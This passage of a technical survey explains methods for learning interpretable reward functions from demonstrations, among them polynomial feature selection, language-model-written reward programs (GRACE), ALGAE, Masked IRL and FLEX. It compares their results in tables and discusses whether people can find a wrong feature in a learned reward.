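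| Random candidates | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500.00 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Selected candidates | −216.84 | 454.90 | −134.64 |
| None (policy trained on the true reward) | −156.99 | 500.00 | −73.50 |

Only the selected features did well on all three tasks. Their advantage over using all the candidates comes almost entirely from CartPole, although they also matched the expert's distribution of states more closely on the other two tasks. The hand-picked features are a weak comparison, because the researchers chose them by trial and error and might have found better ones with more effort.

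The true rewards for CartPole and Acrobot give a constant amount per step until the episode ends. A quadratic reward has a very different form, but it can still lead to similar behaviour.

### Transparent reward models

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to simulated robots with more complicated bodies and adds products of three state variables to the candidate features. For a robot with 17 state variables, this gives 1,139 candidates, far more than the 150 demonstrations.

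They changed the selection rule in two ways. They estimate a path's probability from pairs of consecutive states, which partly accounts for how one state leads to the next. They also add paths from a poorly trained policy and give each a low log-probability, drawn at random from the range of the least probable tenth of the expert's paths. This could help with the upright cup, because if the poor policy tilts the cup, tilt now varies and correlates with low probability.

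| True reward earned | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | 4,923 | 1,157 | 1,222 | 1,681 |
| Hand-picked features | 4,991 | 1,233 | 975 | 1,095 |
| AIRL | 5,264 | 1,856 | 1,289 | −1,189 |
| Selected polynomials | 5,514 | 3,108 | 2,110 | 2,236 |
| Expert | 6,806 | 4,242 | 2,901 | 1,970 |

The selected rewards had 10 to 20 weights, compared with 609 parameters for AIRL's reward network. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward across the expert's paths.

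The true rewards for these robots depend on the distance moved forwards and on the motor torques, neither of which was in the states. The states did include forward speed, which is a good substitute for distance. But no polynomial of a single state can express the torque penalty exactly, so the hypothesis space excluded the true reward. Baimukashev and colleagues expect their rewards to still work when the dynamics change, because the rewards depend only on the state, but they did not run a transfer test.

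### What a polynomial can express

No domain expert chose these features, but someone still chose the state variables and the highest degree. Sometimes that is enough. If the state contains the positions of the robot's gripper (x, y) and of the laptop (x_L, y_L), the squared distance between them is

(x − x_L)² + (y − y_L)² = x² − 2x·x_L + x_L² + y² − 2y·y_L + y_L²

All six terms are quadratic candidates, so a reward with the right weights would still work after somebody moved the laptop. But learning those weights would require demonstrations with several laptop positions, because if x_L is always the same, x·x_L is just a multiple of x.

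Squared distance is also a poor description of what most people want. Moving the cup from 10 to 20 cm away from the laptop increases the squared distance by 0.03 m², while moving it from 100 to 110 cm away increases it by 0.21 m². A reward proportional to squared distance would therefore change more when the cup is already at a safe distance. A preference such as "stay at least 40 cm away" needs a threshold, which FIRL's regression trees can represent but a low-degree polynomial can only approximate.

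### Rewards as programs

A computer program can contain thresholds, loops and logical conditions. In Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, a language model writes the whole reward as a Python function. Earlier systems of this kind needed a description of the task or feedback from the true reward, whereas GRACE works from demonstrations. It has three phases:

1. **Initial programs.** The language model reads some expert paths and writes a first set of reward functions. These should give high values to the expert's states and low values to states from a random policy.
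2. **Evolution.** The algorithm picks one of the better programs and shows the language model its code, some states that it scored wrongly and the values it gave them. The model writes a corrected version. The algorithm repeats this many times and keeps only the best programs in each generation.
3. **New data.** A reinforcement learning agent trains on the best program. Its paths join the negative examples, and evolution starts again.

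The third phase is optional, and the researchers used it only for the simulated robots.

Gradient ascent does not work on program code, so GRACE needs a score to compare programs. It uses AIRL's objective:

fitness(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_negative[log(1 − D(s))]

Here D is AIRL's discriminator, with the program's reward r in place of the network f. If the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5, a program that assigns 2 to expert states and −2 to negative states has a fitness of −0.31, and one that assigns 0 to every state has a fitness of −1.50. GRACE chooses programs to modify with probability proportional to exp(fitness), so it is about 3.3 times as likely to choose the first program as the second.

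This process can build composite features. In BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, an early program treated a task as complete when the agent stood next to the target object. A later version required the target to be in the cell directly in front of the agent, a condition that combines the agent's position, the direction it faces and the target's position. After about ten generations, the language model wrote few new functions and mostly reused existing ones.

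### GRACE on grids, robots and phones

On 20 BabyAI levels, eight expert paths per level were enough for GRACE to find programs that ranked every expert state in the test data above every negative one. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and compared them with agents trained on the true reward and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which had 2,000 expert paths per level.

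| Success rate | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door at a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sort two balls by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

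Training an agent on GRACE's reward programs can work better than training it on the true reward, because the true reward arrives only when the agent succeeds, while GRACE's programs often reward progress toward success.

Some of GRACE's advantage over GAIL comes from better inputs, which makes the comparison less informative. GRACE's programs received the grid as a table of object types and colours, while GAIL's reward model had to learn from pictures of the grid.

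Sapora and colleagues designed the three new levels themselves, so the language model could not have seen solutions to them in its training data. GRACE did not do well on any of them. On two, even the true reward produced almost no successes, so those results are of little use for judging the learned reward. On the matching-door level, however, agents succeeded more than twice as often with the true reward as with GRACE's.

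On simulated robots, GRACE's programs performed about as well as the adversarial methods. The scores below are average returns, and the GRACE column gives results with GPT-4o as the language model.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE | GAIL, 200 paths | AIRL, 200 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
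| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

Both adversarial methods did better on the humanoid, which has the largest state. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model reasons poorly about long lists of numbers. Finding each reward took about 2,000 calls to the model.

AIRL reached 69% to 101% of the true-reward score here. In the tests of polynomial rewards, it reached only 44% of the expert's score on Walker2d and Hopper, and its score on Ant was negative. The two studies used different simulators, but the polynomial method's large lead over AIRL is probably partly due to unusually weak AIRL runs.

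Sapora and colleagues also applied GRACE to recordings of people using Android phones. It learned rewards for setting a timer and for running and pausing a stopwatch, using 8 to 12 demonstrations per task. These reward programs separated the positive and negative examples perfectly. But the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, so a program could score well just by recognising the Clock app. Agents in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, learned these tasks from GRACE's rewards, which is better evidence that the rewards work.

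The hypothesis space of Python reward functions is restricted mainly by their inputs, since Python can compute almost anything from them. GRACE's phone rewards take a text description of the screen as input, and Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that a task like "navigate to the cat" would be hard to program from pixels. They suggest letting programs call an image classifier. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to search for both the agent's inputs and the reward, starting from the simulator's raw state, but it does not learn from demonstrations.

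The language model and the negative examples also limit which programs GRACE finds. On the two-door level, GRACE often wrote rewards that ignored the order in which the agent had to open the doors. On the task of sorting balls by colour, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues note that a suitable negative example would fix either error.

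### Asking for one missing feature

A language model can also propose the features, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits their weights. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, ALGAE. The robot fits a reward with its current features and plans the best path under it. The language model compares this path with the demonstration, names one feature that explains the difference and writes code to compute it. The robot adds the feature, refits the weights and repeats these steps until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

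ALGAE resembles FERL, but the language model replaces the teacher. In simulated tests, Peng and colleagues taught it a single preference and then moved the relevant objects. On a scale from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best), ALGAE scored 0.93 when the robot had to avoid a laptop. A reward learned from the full state scored 0.38, no better than choosing a path at random. When the robot had to keep away from a person, ALGAE scored 0.53, the same as a reward that the language model wrote without access to the demonstrations.

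The researchers still supplied a good deal of information. They decided when to stop by comparing paths using the true features, which a real robot would not have. They also told the language model that the cup was fragile and might slip, and asked for features based on the robot's position relative to visible objects. These prompts make a feature like height above the table much easier to guess.

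### Masked IRL

The robot can learn which parts of its state to ignore instead of adding features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers in the state as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0), which gives a mask m. The reward is a neural network r(s | ℓ) that takes the state s and the instruction ℓ as input.

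The training loss has two parts:

J = L_IRL + λL_mask

L_mask = E[Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|]

L_IRL is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its j-th number. If that number is irrelevant, any resulting change in the reward adds to the loss. For example, if the network wrongly gives 0.4 units of reward per unit of table height, the average change is 0.2, so this input adds 0.2 to the loss at every state.

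With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask. Setting the inputs marked irrelevant to zero would be simpler, but the network could then never use the laptop's position if the language model wrongly marked it as irrelevant.

The mask can't rule out every wrong reward. For the laptop instruction, the positions of the gripper and the laptop are both relevant. A reward that penalises the left end of the table depends only on the gripper's position, so it adds nothing to the masking loss. Only demonstrations with the laptop in different places can rule it out, and Hwang and colleagues generated their demonstrations from 20 arrangements of the objects.

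### Unclear instructions

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away". Masked IRL gives the language model the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the demonstration bends away from the table, the model can infer that the person meant "Stay away from the table". When several interpretations fit, the model returns all of them.

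In tests with six simple preferences, the correct reading was among the model's answers 76.4% of the time. Clarifying the instructions made the masks more accurate:

| Instruction | Share of marked inputs that were relevant | Share of relevant inputs that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by the language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

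### Data and generalisation

Hwang and colleagues simulated people with up to five preferences about how a robot arm hands over a coffee mug. Each of the five features could attract, repel or not matter, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 combinations, excluding the case where none matters. The baseline, the same network without masks, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to predict with comparable accuracy which of two paths a person would prefer. Setting the irrelevant inputs to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks.

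When the instructions were unclear, Masked IRL with clarification was 21.4% more accurate than the baseline on new preferences. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

The Masked IRL study also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a real robot arm. With the language model's masks, Masked IRL lost 44.8% less true reward than the baseline when each learned reward was used to choose the best path from a test set. With perfect masks, it lost 59.4% less.

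### Editing features with corrections

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method in which a language model adds, generalises and removes features. Removal is needed because a robot that only adds features will eventually have too many. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, generalise it to all electronics so that it also covers a phone, and remove an irrelevant feature such as the distance to a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

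The generalising step builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and uses a language model to choose which familiar object each new object should be treated as. If a person demonstrates packing a paintbrush, the model might infer that they are packing art supplies. The robot would then treat modelling clay, but not a toothbrush, like the paintbrush. In simulations with over 50 new objects, *GIFT* predicted preferences 7% to 20% better than the next best method. The result depends on how broadly the model describes the goal, since "painting supplies" would leave out the clay.

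The researchers tested FLEX on seven grid-world problems, each requiring a different combination of edits. FLEX averaged between 0.91 and 1.00 on the scale from worst to best path, while ALGAE fell as low as 0.59. The problems favoured FLEX because ALGAE can only add features, so it was bound to fail when it had to remove one. A fairer comparison is with a single prompt that let the language model rewrite the feature list without restrictions. This approach scored between 0.64 and 0.99, so dividing the task into steps seems to help.

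FLEX made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials when adding features, 5.7% when generalising them and 3.8% when removing them. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. Twelve people used FLEX to correct a simulated arm. They rated it significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and for task performance (p = 0.035).

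FLEX can generalise only by using properties that someone has already listed for each object. The laptop, for example, is listed as "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". The prompt instructs the language model to use only listed properties, so a feature for electronic objects would ignore the phone if nobody had listed it as electronic. The researchers also say that the method works for common preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. A stronger language model might make fewer wrong edits, but it could not guess an unusual preference that the person had never mentioned.

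### Can a person spot a wrong feature?

Formulas and programs should be easier to check than neural networks. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards often relied on incidental details of the environment. The standard tools for showing which inputs matter did not help much, because they often highlighted irrelevant changes in the reward.

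GRACE's reward for setting a timer is easy to check. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the first digits correctly and 100 for the exact time. According to a comment in the code, the right digits count as success even if the timer has not started. Someone who wanted the timer to run would notice the problem immediately. A reader could also see that a reward for opening two doors doesn't check the order in which they are opened.

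The HalfCheetah reward is harder to read, although it has only 12 terms:

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ − 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

The variable s₈ is forward speed, so the term 1.59s₈ rewards running forwards. The researchers, who designed the method, also interpret the negative weights on s₂ and s₁₆ as a penalty on motor use, like the one in the true reward. But both variables appear only in products. When s₈ is 1, the term −0.06s₁₆s₈ lowers the reward by 0.12 if s₁₆ is 2 and raises it by 0.12 if s₁₆ is −2. A penalty on motor use would lower the reward in both cases, so the researchers misread these weights.

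They also edited the formula. Doubling the weight on s₈ increased the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving the weight reduced the speed to 0.09. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the standard deviations are between 0.08 and 0.18, so the speeds overlap heavily.

Comments can be misleading too. In GRACE's program for the Hopper robot, a comment describes one line as a bonus for negative values of feature 0, but the line actually lowers the reward for them. Together, the lines about this feature lower the reward by 2 when its value is 1 and by 2.5 when its value is −1. The program therefore penalises negative values more, the opposite of what the comments describe. Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still performed well, so their scores would not have revealed the mistake.

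Other readable forms may be easier to check. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) found that decision-tree rewards were broadly competitive with neural networks, even on difficult tasks. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) reports some evidence that such trees can reveal a misaligned reward. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* found that rewriting a reward in a simpler equivalent form often made it much easier to understand.

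There is little evidence about whether ordinary users would find a wrong feature. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) noted that researchers had no comprehensive way to measure how well people understand a reward. The studies of GRACE and of polynomial rewards did not test whether readers could find a wrong feature, and FLEX's participants corrected the robot after watching it move. Researchers could test this directly by giving people rewards with a planted wrong feature and counting how many people found it.

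The robot can also ask a person about named features, which does not require anyone to read the whole reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies features that the first demonstrations left unclear and asks the person to pay attention to them in a few more demonstrations. It gives each feature its own β, which is low for the unclear features in the first demonstrations, so that the robot does not conclude that the person doesn't care about a feature when they just weren't paying attention to it.
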